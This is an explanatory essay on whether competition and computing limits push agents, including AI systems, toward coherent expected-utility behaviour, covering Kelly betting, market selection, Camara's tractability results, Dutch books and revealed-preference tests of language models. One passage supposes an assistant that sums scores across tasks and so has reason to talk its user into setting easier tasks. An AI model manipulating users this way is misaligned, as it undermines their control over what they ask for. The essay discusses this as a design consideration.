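Competition between organisms can be circular too. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* reports an experiment on yeast infected with a "killer" virus. Selection acted on the viruses inside each cell as well as on the cells, and some of the resulting populations were less fit than their ancestors. So even if each new type can displace the one before it, the latest type may not beat the first.

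### A good bet and how much to stake on it

With investors, we can measure success in money and calculate who will prosper. Suppose a gambler can make the same bet as often as she likes. She wins 60% of the time, and each win pays her as much as she staked. If she stakes a fraction f of her money in every round, a win multiplies her money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n rounds with w wins, she has

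starting money × (1 + f)ʷ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʷ

In a long series of rounds, the share of wins will almost certainly be close to 60%. Her typical growth rate per round is therefore

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published the general method in 1956, and gamblers now call such a stake a Kelly bet.

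| Stake in each round | Expected gain per round | Typical growth per round | What $100 becomes after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $450 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $749 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $78 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% | $3 |
| 100% | 20% | Loses everything | $0 |

Someone who wants to maximise her expected money should stake all of it every time, because each dollar she stakes brings an expected gain of 20 cents. But her first loss will leave her with nothing. She has a 0.6% chance of still having any money after ten rounds, and less than one chance in a billion trillion after a hundred. Her expected wealth after a hundred rounds is still over $8 billion, because she would have an enormous fortune if she won every round.

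Competition removes this gambler even though she is coherent. Her utility function is the amount of money she has, and her choices satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Her strategy isn't dominated either, since no other strategy would have left her as rich after a hundred wins.

The blogger profmcinerney, in *Never Bet It All*, notes that a Kelly bettor does worse than someone who stakes everything while the other's luck holds, but almost never ends up with nothing. *How Animals Play the Odds*, by the same blogger, describes a similar trade-off in nature, which biologists call bet-hedging, where lineages survive unpredictable catastrophes by giving up some of their success in good years. The idea goes back to Dan Cohen's 1966 model of how many of a plant's seeds should sprout each year.

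The plant's problem can be exactly the same as the gambler's. Suppose that 60% of years are good, that a seed that sprouts leaves two seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and that all dormant seeds survive. If a fraction f of the seeds sprout, a good year multiplies their number by 1 + f and a bad year multiplies it by 1 − f. The lineage grows fastest if 20% sprout. If they all sprout, the first bad year wipes out the lineage.

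The danger comes from having every seed or dollar depend on the same event. Suppose a thousand copies of a trading program each make an independent bet of this kind and share out their winnings after every round. If each copy stakes everything, about 600 will win, and the group's money will grow by about 20% each round. So a preference for expected money that can ruin a lone gambler can also enrich a large group that spreads its risks.

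### The market selection hypothesis

In the 1950s, economists including Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition removes people who make bad decisions, so we can predict a market's behaviour by assuming that its participants are rational. The version about traders, called the market selection hypothesis, predicts that wealth will pass from traders with inaccurate beliefs to those with accurate ones.

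Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied this mathematically in 1992. A version of their model has a 60% chance of a wet year, and two kinds of ticket. One pays out if the year is wet and the other if it is dry. Every year, Ana puts 60% of her savings into wet tickets and 40% into dry ones, and Ben puts 70% into wet tickets and 30% into dry ones. They pay the same prices, so we can compare their wealth without knowing what the prices are:

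- After a wet year, Ana's wealth as a multiple of Ben's changes by a factor of 60/70.
- After a dry year, it changes by a factor of 40/30.

Ben gains on her in most years, but she gains more in each dry year than he does in each wet one. On average the ratio grows by

0.6 ln(60/70) + 0.4 ln(40/30) ≈ 0.023

or about 2.3% a year. If they start with equal wealth and 60 of the next 100 years are wet, Ana will end up nearly ten times as rich as Ben.

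Ben may be just as coherent as Ana. If he thinks the chance of a wet year is 70% and his utility is the logarithm of his wealth, he has invested exactly as he should, and he loses because his forecast is wrong.

Blume and Easley found that if everyone saves the same share of their wealth, traders who maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, using accurate probabilities, will eventually own everything. But if nobody follows that rule, the most accurate forecaster need not win. We can see why by giving the even-money bet to people with different beliefs and preferences:

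| Bettor | Stake | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds; utility is the logarithm of money | 20% | 2.0% |
| Thinks the chance of winning is 65%; utility is the logarithm of money | 30% | 1.5% |
| Knows the odds; utility is the square root of money | 38% | 0.1% |
| Knows the odds; utility is money | 100% | Loses everything |

The bettor who has the odds wrong grows richer much faster than two bettors who have them right, because his mistake leads him to stake only a little too much for steady growth, while their preferences lead them to stake far too much. The square-root bettor would always refuse a fair bet, so she isn't reckless by ordinary standards.

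### When traders choose how much to save

In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni showed that accurate forecasters do win if traders also choose how much to save and are equally patient. His model assumes complete markets, meaning traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible event.

The proof uses the same rule as the hospital's budget, that the last dollar should do equal good wherever it goes. Here a trader divides her wealth between consumption at different times and after different series of events. Let h be one such series, for example "wet, wet, dry", lasting t years. For trader i, the rule is

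βᵢᵗ × πᵢ(h) × uᵢ′(cᵢ) = λᵢ × q(h)

On the left, βᵢ is her patience, the weight she gives to next year compared with this one. She gives h the probability πᵢ(h), and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is the extra utility she would get from consuming a little more after h. On the right, q(h) is the market price of a dollar paid after h, and λᵢ, her Lagrange multiplier, is the value to her of another dollar of wealth.

Ana and Ben face the same prices, so we can divide Ben's equation by Ana's and rearrange:

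u_B′(c_B) / u_A′(c_A) = (λ_B / λ_A) × (β_A / β_B)ᵗ × π_A(h) / π_B(h)

The argument then has four steps:

1. If Ana and Ben are equally patient, the middle term is always 1.
2. If Ana's probabilities are right and Ben's stay wrong, the series of events that actually happens will become more and more probable on her view compared with his. The last term almost certainly grows without limit.
3. The extra utility Ana would get from more consumption can't fall to zero, because there is only a limited amount for her to consume.
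4. The extra utility Ben would get must therefore grow without limit. This happens only if his consumption shrinks towards nothing.

The exact shape of the investors' utility functions doesn't affect the outcome, but the theorem assumes that extra consumption becomes enormously valuable to anyone who has almost none. The gambler who stakes everything doesn't meet this assumption because she values every dollar equally, so her ruin doesn't contradict the theorem.

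If Ben is more patient than Ana, he can survive his mistakes. Suppose β is 0.95 for Ana and 0.98 for Ben. The middle term then shrinks by about 3.1% a year, while the last grows by 2.3%. Ben will eventually consume nearly everything, although he is always wrong about the weather. Blume and Easley showed in 2006 that with complete markets and a limited total supply of goods, only patience and beliefs determine who survives. They also found that competition favours people who learn from experience by the rules of probability, as long as they initially give the truth some chance.

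These theorems assume that every trader already maximises expected utility, so they can show which coherent traders will displace other coherent traders, but not that coherent traders will displace incoherent ones.

### When some bets are impossible

Blume and Easley's 2006 paper also shows that the market selection hypothesis can fail when markets are incomplete, meaning that people can't bet on or insure against some events, such as losing a particular job.

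Suppose Ana and a pessimist called Cal can invest only in shares of one farm, with no tickets on the weather. A good year multiplies the value of their savings by 1.2 and a bad year multiplies it by 0.9. The true chance of a good year is 60%, but Cal thinks it is 40%. Both have β = 0.96 and the utility function u(c) = −1/c, which makes them fairly cautious. To maximise expected utility, each should save a share s of their wealth every year, where

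s² = β × (the expected value of 1 divided by the return)

For Ana, the expected value is 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.944, so she saves about 95.2% of her wealth and consumes the rest. For Cal, it is 0.4/1.2 + 0.6/0.9 = 1, so he saves about 98.0%. They earn the same return on what they save, so the ratio of Cal's wealth to Ana's grows by about 2.9% a year. If they start with equal wealth, he will be about four times as rich as she is after 50 years.

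With complete markets, Ana could have profited from his pessimism by selling him insurance against bad years at a price he thought cheap. Without them, his false belief only makes him save more. Real markets have many such gaps, so we can't infer from people's wealth that they have accurate beliefs, let alone consistent preferences.

### Competition and self-correction

Money pumps still matter for competition, because an agent that wastes resources will fall behind one that is otherwise alike. Suppose two people make Kelly bets of 20%, and one of them also has circular preferences about pizza toppings, which lose her 1% of her wealth every round. After 69 rounds she will have half as much as the other.

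But agents usually differ in other ways too. Even after she pays for the pizza, her wealth grows by about 1% per round, ten times as fast as that of the square-root bettor, whose preferences are consistent. Accurate forecasts, patience and moderate stakes can make up for a lot of inconsistency.

A reader of the March 2026 LessWrong essay on independence asked whether, in a free market full of clever AI agents, those that satisfied the independence axiom would gradually gain more resources than the rest. These calculations suggest they would not always. Lara Buchak defends agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes and violate independence. If such an agent judges each round separately, treats a 60% chance of winning as 55%, and has a logarithmic utility function, it will stake 10% each round and its money will grow by 1.5% per round. After 1,000 rounds with 600 wins, it will have over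 a million times as much money as the square-root bettor, if they started with the same amount. A Kelly bettor who satisfies independence would beat them both, but so would a bettor with no utility function who staked 20% out of habit.

The results are different if agents correct themselves, as Omohundro expects. An agent that examines its own choices will judge a loss by its own preferences. The gambler who stakes everything would find nothing to change however often she checked her reasoning, because she thinks a tiny chance of unimaginable wealth is worth almost certain ruin. Success in a competition depends on how much each agent has left to invest or to raise its young on, whether or not it wanted to keep it. A donor who gives her whole fortune to a malaria charity one year has no influence on the market the next, although she may have wasted nothing and got exactly what she wanted.

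## A shopper with too many options: the cost of computing consistent choices

Working out which option is best takes time and energy, so an agent can waste resources by thinking too much as well as by choosing badly. Suppose a shopper has to decide whether to buy each of 100 items. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible baskets, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer checking a trillion baskets a second would need about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe. As van Rooij, Stege and Kadlec (2005) note in *Sources of complexity in subset choice*, the number of possible selections grows exponentially with the number of items, because each new item doubles it.

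Milk is worth more to someone who also has cereal, and apples are worth less to someone who already has oranges. If items didn't affect each other's value, the shopper could make 100 separate decisions and ignore nearly all of the possible baskets. When many items affect each other's value, no known method always finds the best basket in a reasonable time.

### What a consistent shopper can compute

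Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, works out what this means for expected utility theory. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper chooses between two tickets for an apple. One pays out if a coin lands heads, and the other if it lands tails. She has the same choice for a pear, based on the same coin toss. She likes both fruits equally and can eat only one before the other spoils. If she takes heads for the apple and tails for the pear, she is certain to have fruit. If she takes heads for both, she has only an even chance. When she considers either fruit by itself, its two tickets are equally good, so if she decides about each fruit separately, she may end up with only the even chance.

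Economists call this way of deciding narrow choice bracketing. With two fruits the shopper doesn't need it, because she can compare all four combinations. But suppose there are many fruits and a draw with many possible results, and each result makes two of the tickets on offer pay out, each for a different fruit. To get the best chance of having something to eat, she would have to solve a logic puzzle called MAX 2-SAT. No known method always solves this puzzle in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. If the time grows with the square of the length, for example, a list of options twice as long takes four times as long.

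No such method exists if P ≠ NP, a conjecture which says, roughly, that for some problems it is easy to check a solution but hard to find one. In a 2018 poll, 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed it. Camara's first theorem assumes this conjecture and three things about the chooser:

- Its choices maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function. They do so in every choice between two lotteries, and in every set of decisions that it could make independently of each other.
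- A computer could make all these choices in polynomial time.
- The items are interchangeable, so that two units of the first and one of the second are as good as one of the first and two of the second.

The utility function must then be a sum with one term for each item, so the chooser behaves as though it decided about each item separately. For instance, an investor who cares only about her total income must be neutral about risk, because only a linear utility function of the total splits into a sum. The gambler could use the logarithm of her wealth to choose her stake because she had only one bet to consider at a time.

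Groceries aren't interchangeable, and the shopper has more freedom once we stop assuming they are. Camara imagines a shopper who considers cereal, milk and jam together, then napkins, then beef and chicken, then apples and oranges. If she divided 100 items into 20 groups of five, each group would have 32 possible combinations, so she would have only 640 to check. She can also let one decision affect many others. If she is choosing between two cities and deciding whether to buy each of 99 products, such as snow boots and swimsuits, she can make 99 separate decisions for each city and then compare the two plans.

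Camara calls this more general method dynamic choice bracketing. Under a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, a chooser that is both consistent and fast enough must behave as though it used a version of this method in which the largest group grows by only about a fixed amount each time the number of items doubles. A shopper whose items all affect each other's value can't meet this condition.

Many people do seem to make each decision separately, which is called narrow bracketing. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) tests this by giving people different pairs of decisions that can lead to some of the same overall results. Anyone who considered both decisions in a pair together would care only about the overall result. In the experiments, which included a shopping task, narrow bracketing best described about three quarters of the subjects.

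We couldn't tell from one basket that a shopper had broken Camara's theorem, because she might have memorised the best answer for that shop. The theorem concerns how her choices vary across all possible shops. Camara contrasts the theorem with a 2011 result by Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman about shoppers who have a budget and face no risk. If a finite record of such a shopper's purchases fits any utility function, it also fits one she could maximise in polynomial time.

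### When the inconsistent shopper does better

Bracketing makes the shopper consistent, but it can stop her from getting what she wants. Suppose she again needs just one piece of fruit, and a machine will draw one of 102 numbered balls. For each of 100 fruits, numbered 1 to 100, she must choose between two tickets. One wins her that fruit if the machine draws ball 101 or 102, and the other wins it only if the machine draws the ball with that fruit's number.

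A shopper who brackets narrowly considers each choice separately, so she takes the first kind of ticket every time because it is always twice as likely to win. She then has a 2% chance of getting 100 pieces of fruit and a 98% chance of getting none. Her choices are coherent because they maximise the expected number of pieces, even though she wanted only one.

Now suppose she goes through the fruits in order, taking into account her earlier choices but not her later ones. For the first fruit, she takes the ticket for balls 101 and 102. Another ticket for those balls would add nothing, so for each of the other 99 fruits she takes the one with its own number. She now gets fruit unless ball 1 comes up, a 99% chance. She does at least as well as the coherent shopper whichever ball comes up, and usually better, so the coherent shopper has followed a strategy that is dominated by the standard of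 her own goal.

Computer scientists call this second method a greedy algorithm. Camara proves that it always achieves at least half of the best possible expected value, as long as more is never worse and returns diminish. But it doesn't maximise the expected value of any continuous utility function. If a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP is true, then for many goals, such as the square root of the total amount of fruit, no chooser that is both consistent and fast enough can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result as the number of decisions grows. A chooser can have any two of consistency, speed and a guaranteed share of the best result if it gives up the third.

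The greedy shopper can still make mistakes. Suppose there are three balls and these tickets:

| Fruit | Red ticket pays if the ball is | Green ticket pays if the ball is |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| Pear | 1 or 2 | 1 |

If she starts with the apple, she takes the red apple ticket. Neither pear ticket then improves her chances, so she gets fruit two times in three. If she starts with the pear, she takes the red pear ticket and then the green apple ticket, and is certain to get fruit.

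She could reduce such mistakes by trying several methods and keeping the best result. Camara shows that a shopper with any fast, consistent method can also run the greedy algorithm and take the better basket. She never does worse than with the consistent method alone, and sometimes does better. But her choices are no longer consistent, because which method decides them depends on what is on offer.

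In *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara answers the objection that these theorems concern only the hardest cases. Suppose a method takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. Someone in a hurry could stop after a minute each time and pick something reasonable if they had no answer. Camara accepts that this may be sensible, but points out that the person's choices would no longer satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which allow no exceptions. That is a good reply if the claim is that a capable agent must be coherent, but it matters less to someone who wants to predict an AI system and would accept being right 99% of the time.

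### Three runners and a bounded bookmaker

Consistent beliefs can be as hard to compute as consistent choices. Suppose a program gives Ann, Bob and Cal each a 50% chance of winning a race that can have only one winner. Any two of these forecasts are consistent, since they add up to 100%, but all three together are inconsistent, since they add up to 150%.

A trader who looks at only two runners at a time can't make a sure profit from the program, but one who looks at all three can. He sells the program a third of a $1 ticket on each runner, for 50 cents altogether. At most one runner wins, so he pays out at most 33⅓ cents and gains at least 16⅔ cents.

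*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates a known result about such Dutch books. If the trader can buy or sell tickets that could pay out up to $1 in total, the largest profit he can guarantee, in dollars, equals the distance from the program's beliefs to the nearest consistent set. This distance is the largest change that any single belief needs. Here the nearest consistent forecasts are 33⅓% for each runner, so each forecast has to fall by 16⅔ percentage points, and the trader can guarantee a profit of 16⅔ cents. He can't guarantee more because he could guarantee nothing at the consistent prices, and changing each price by at most 16⅔ cents can add at most 16⅔ cents to his profit on $1 of tickets.

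Dragonevskiy then asks how much a trader can win by combining bets on at most k related statements. For any fixed k, a computer can check all the relevant groups in polynomial time. Checking all the statements together is NP-complete, which makes it as hard in general as MAX 2-SAT. Some cases are still easy, such as a race with 100 runners, where the program only has to add 100 numbers. But if the statements have complicated logical relations, the program may have to consider an enormous number of combinations of true and false statements.

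Checking statements for consistency can take a lot of work even if a program only checks groups up to a fixed size. A set of 100 statements contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, but over 17 trillion groups of ten. A program with limited time can therefore remove the simpler inconsistencies from its beliefs and still have others that appear only in larger groups.

Dragonevskiy also tested language models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Their answers were nearly consistent when the questions had the same format. But by combining bets across different formats, or on a claim and its negation, a bettor could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. Training one model against a program that looked for such bets cut the profit on negations to about a hundredth of its previous level, but half of the training runs made the model's answers uninformative. Adding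 a reward for well-calibrated answers solved this problem without making the model less accurate at its tasks.

### When is a repair worth making?

Suppose an agent finds an inconsistency that could cost it L dollars, and there is a probability p that it ever will. Repairing it costs c dollars in computing time. The agent should make the repair if

p × L > c

If the program trades tickets worth up to $100 on the race, it can lose $16.67 for certain to a trader who notices its mistake. If such a trader has a 10% chance of turning up, and the program would correct itself after one loss, its expected loss is $1.67, so it should pay $1 for the repair but not $5. If it would never notice its losses, the same trader could keep coming back, and a more expensive repair would be worthwhile.

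The loss can also include bad decisions that don't involve a trader. We can score the three forecasts by adding up their squared errors, so a lower score is better. The program scores 0.75 whoever wins. With 33⅓% for each runner, it would score 0.67 if one of the three won and 0.33 if none did. Dragonevskiy shows that a similar repair, which replaces inconsistent beliefs with the nearest consistent ones by straight-line distance, always improves this score.

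But an agent can apply the rule only to inconsistencies it has found, and looking for them also uses resources. It has to decide which of the 17 trillion groups of ten to check before it knows what is in them. A sensible agent would start with beliefs it often uses together and leave many other groups unchecked.

Bales similarly compares the costs and benefits for advanced AI, and argues that being impossible to exploit is less beneficial than it might seem. Someone can exploit an AI system's preferences only if they know about them and have the means to do so. If the preferences concern a rare mineral, for example, the exploiter needs some of the mineral. Coherent agents are also vulnerable to fraud, threats, and people who know more than they do about the stock market. Developers might therefore protect a system better by teaching it about finance than by removing its last inconsistencies.

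Companies seem to survive with preferences that go in circles. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a board that decides by majority vote. Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards still use majority voting. Bales infers that the risk of exploitation is small in practice, or that majority voting has advantages that outweigh it.

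Removing a cycle from an agent's preferences can also make things worse by the agent's own standards. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing a successor without this cycle. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C to A, so it would see this as paying for a worse outcome.

Nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity, such as the machine that would accept no extra risk of destruction for any sum of money. Bales doubts that a swindler could easily exploit such an agent in another way. For example, a swindler might offer an infinite benefit for £100 to an AI system that gave infinite weight to preventing the suffering of infinitely many people, but the system would have to consider whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere, especially since the swindler may be lying.

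Bales doesn't think the difficulty of computing expected utility settles the matter. An agent can make the calculation easier by describing the world in less detail, though it then can't respond to differences it has left out. It can also use a fast approximation.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, draw on Bales and Camara to argue that AI developers needn't aim for systems that are coherent everywhere. They prefer systems that behave like tools, with consistent preferences within each task but no preferences between tasks. An assistant that added up its scores across tasks would have a reason to talk its user into setting easier ones. One with a preferential gap between different series of tasks would do its best at whatever the user asked, without trying to influence the next request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is still unclear how to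 build such gaps into large systems.

### Mistakes that a weaker observer can't see

Yudkowsky responds to the objection that perfect coherence takes too much computing in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he says that humans won't be able to see any circular choices a powerful AI system still makes.

For example, you can predict that the greedy shopper with three balls will do worse if you show her the apple first, but only by comparing four combinations of tickets. A powerful AI system could compare them instantly, so it has probably corrected the mistake already. With 100 fruits and a complicated draw, the system may well miss the best combination, and you will miss it too.

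Arbital describes several exceptions. A lapse that never makes the agent worse off isn't worth even a little computing to fix, so humans might be able to predict it. People might also run a fixed method on a huge amount of hardware and prevent the system from improving itself. The process that produces the system might also fail to remove a particular kind of inconsistency.

Dragonevskiy gives a possible example of the last exception. Suppose half of a language model's training texts assert a claim and half deny it, but 80% of the formal texts assert it and only 20% of the casual ones do. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will put the claim's probability at 80% when someone asks formally and 20% when someone asks casually. A trader can sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 80 cents in the formal style, buy it back for 20 cents in the casual style, and keep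 60 cents. More data of the same kind won't help, because the training never compares the two answers. The model or its developers may still correct the inconsistency later if they notice the losses.

Another exception arises when the weaker observer sets the problem. With a laptop, you can multiply two different thousand-digit primes and ask an AI system for the last digit of the smaller one, which must be 1, 3, 7 or 9. A system that can't factor the product will give each digit about a 25% chance, whereas perfectly consistent beliefs would give the correct one 100%, because the product determines its prime factors. You can predict this large inconsistency because you chose the primes, but you probably couldn't make money from it, since a sensible system would refuse to bet against the person who wrote the puzzle.

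Yudkowsky's reply supports only limited predictions about problems you didn't design. If you know the system's preferences over the 100 items, you can expect its basket to be at least as good as any you can find. You can't tell which basket it will choose, because you can't compute the best one, and the system may not have found it either. Someone with more computing power might also find a mistake in its choices and exploit it. Arbital advises developers not to make safety depend on an advanced system becoming coherent, unless they have other safeguards in case it doesn't.

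## Language models given a shopping budget

Checking whether some utility function fits a shopper's past purchases is easy, even though finding her best basket may take more computing power than anyone has. Economists have a standard test for this fit, and since 2023 they have used it on language models by giving the models budgets to spend.

### Purchases that contradict each other

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears, and their prices change overnight:

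| Day | Apple | Pear | She buys | She pays | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | $5 | $4 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | $5 | $4 |

She buys more of whichever fruit is more expensive. If she had bought each day's basket on the other day, she would have paid $8 instead of $10 for the same fruit.

No utility function fits these purchases if more fruit always has a higher utility. On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and spent the remaining dollar on another apple. She bought Monday's basket instead, so it must have a higher utility than Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket and an extra pear, so Tuesday's basket must have a higher utility than Monday's. (Without the assumption that more is better, a function that gave every basket the same utility would fit any purchases.)

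Contradictions can also involve longer chains of purchases. Here, one purchase "beats" another if the shopper could have afforded the second basket when she bought the first. Her purchases violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference if they form a circle in which each beats the next and at least one of the baskets she turned down would have cost less than the one she bought instead.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a utility function fits a set of purchases exactly when they contain no such circle, and Hal Varian gave the theorem its usual form in 1982. Let the shopper buy basket xₜ at prices pₜ, and write p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p. As Andrews (2026) sets out in *Revealed Rationality*, these three statements are equivalent:

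- The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
- There are numbers uₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ above zero, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
- Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function has its highest affordable value at each basket she bought.

The hardest part of the proof is to show that the numbers exist whenever there is no circle. Once we have them, we can define U(x) as the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) over all the purchases. This function fits them for the following reasons:

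1. For a basket xₜ that she bought, purchase t itself gives the value uₜ. The inequalities ensure that no other purchase gives a lower one, so U(xₜ) = uₜ.
2. If she could have afforded some other basket x on that occasion, it cost no more than xₜ. Purchase t then gives x a value of at most uₜ, so U(x) is at most uₜ.
3. She therefore bought a basket with the highest utility she could afford.

As in the hospital, λₜ is the value of another dollar. Suppose the shopper had bought three apples and one pear on Monday, and one apple and three pears on Tuesday. Each basket cost $5 on the day it was bought and would have cost $7 on the other day. We can set both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1. The utility of a apples and b pears is then the smaller of a + 2b − 5 and 2a + b − 5.

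A circle always means that the shopper could have bought the same goods for less, but she can waste money even when there is no circle. Suppose each fruit costs $1 on Monday, when she has $2, and $2 on Tuesday, when she has $20. She buys one of each on Monday and five of each on Tuesday. Swapping the two days' baskets would have saved her $8, but she couldn't have afforded the larger one on Monday. The theorem takes each day's budget as fixed, so it ignores what she might have saved by borrowing.

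### The efficiency index

Afriat's efficiency index measures how far a set of purchases is from passing the consistency test. The calculation reduces each budget to a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and counts a basket as one she turned down only if it fits within the reduced budget. The index is the largest e that removes all the contradictions, or the limit of such values if there is no largest.

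In the first example, each day's rejected basket cost 4/5 of what she spent. If e is above 0.8, each rejected basket still costs less than that day's reduced budget, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8, each costs exactly the reduced budget, so she could be indifferent between the two baskets, and her index is 0.8.

A shopper can have an index near 1 and still waste a lot of money. Suppose apples and pears both cost $1, and he buys 100 apples for $100. Apples then fall to 50 cents, and he buys 99 pears for $99. Buying the pears first and the apples second would have saved him $50, about a quarter of what he spent. But removing one of the two comparisons is enough to break the circle, and the first disappears as soon as e falls below 0.99, so his index is 0.99. If he had bought 100 pears the second time, the two bundles would have tied at $100 under the first prices. His index would then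 have been exactly 1, even though his purchases would still have failed the test. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range.

A high score also means little if almost any purchases would have earned it. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) gives an example with two budgets in which about 82% of possible choices pass the test when there are two goods, and about 95% when there are three. The paper also proves that, for a fixed number of purchases and under mild conditions on prices, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. Andrews expects the test to be more demanding for language models in richer settings, because they can answer so many questions, but this will only help if the number of purchases grows along with the number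 of goods.

Even a demanding test can't show whether the buyer's goals are good, and many utility functions may fit the same purchases. A buyer can also pass without maximising expected utility. Suppose one of two accounts will pay out, with equal probability, and a point invested in account B earns twice as much as a point in A. An investor who always puts everything in A passes with a score of 1, although B would give her the same chance of twice the money. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes stricter versions of the index that test for such mistakes and for expected utility maximisation.

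### GPT's 10,000 purchases

The first study to give the test to a language model was *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each task it divided 100 points between two things at stated prices:

- Risk: two investments that pay out in different circumstances.
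- Time: money today and money in a month.
- Social: money for itself and money for a stranger.
- Food: meat and tomatoes.

Each run consisted of 25 tasks of the same kind, and the experimenters did 100 runs of each kind, for a total of 10,000 tasks. They also gave the tasks to 347 people from a representative American sample. To check that the test was demanding enough, they simulated buyers who chose at random, and 99.9% of these failed.

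The table shows the average efficiency index. For the last two columns, the experimenters changed how they presented the prices or the choices.

| Kind of choice | People | GPT | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

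GPT made no contradictory choices in 81 to 95 of the 100 runs, depending on the kind of task. Telling it to act as an elderly person, a child or a college graduate made no significant difference.

The rewording changed "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit". GPT could buy the same things as before, but its average score on the social tasks fell from 0.997 to 0.698. It also mostly stopped buying less of a good when its price rose. People's scores fell too, but not as far. If GPT had been efficiently pursuing a fixed goal, the wording of the prices should not have mattered so much.

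### Newer models

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with two large models and two small ones:

| Model | Risk | Social |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |

Average human scores in comparable experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for social choices. The small models scored lower when they had to answer all 25 questions at once or pick from a list of 21 options. Answering all the questions at once did not lower the scores of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

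Wang, Yao and their co-authors found that assigning the models a gender, age or occupation had no effect. But according to Andrews, Wen found in 2025 that giving a model the role of an economist or a biotechnology expert made it substantially less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the type of choice. Afriat's theorem assumes a single buyer, and it isn't obvious that a model playing two roles should count as one buyer.

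Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on investments with different average returns and levels of risk. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. Their rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and they reliably rejected an investment with a lower return and more risk than another. But moving an option within the list, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model favoured an option. These shifts changed the model's choice only when two options were nearly tied.

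All twelve models were averse to risk, though to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster then trained an openly available model to have particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. Developers can therefore choose a consistent utility function for investments and train a model to have it, even if the model has never lost money through inconsistency.

### Running a business

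Budget tasks end after one purchase, which has no later consequences for the model. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a test closer to real commerce by putting a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. By Anthropic's account, the shop lost money over time, and staff talked Claude into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

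Simulations let researchers measure such waste over longer periods. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, had five models each manage 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Each started with 40,000 yuan and instructions to finish with the highest possible net assets. The table gives averages over three runs and compares them with a conventional stock-control program:

| Manager | Final assets (yuan) | Stock wasted | Shelf space filled |
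|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 0.60% | 89% |
| Stock-control program | 211,000 | 0.17% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 0.60% | 42% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 threw away the least stock but made the second-lowest profit, partly because a machine was empty a quarter of the time. An agent that avoids one visible kind of waste can still lose much more through missed opportunities.

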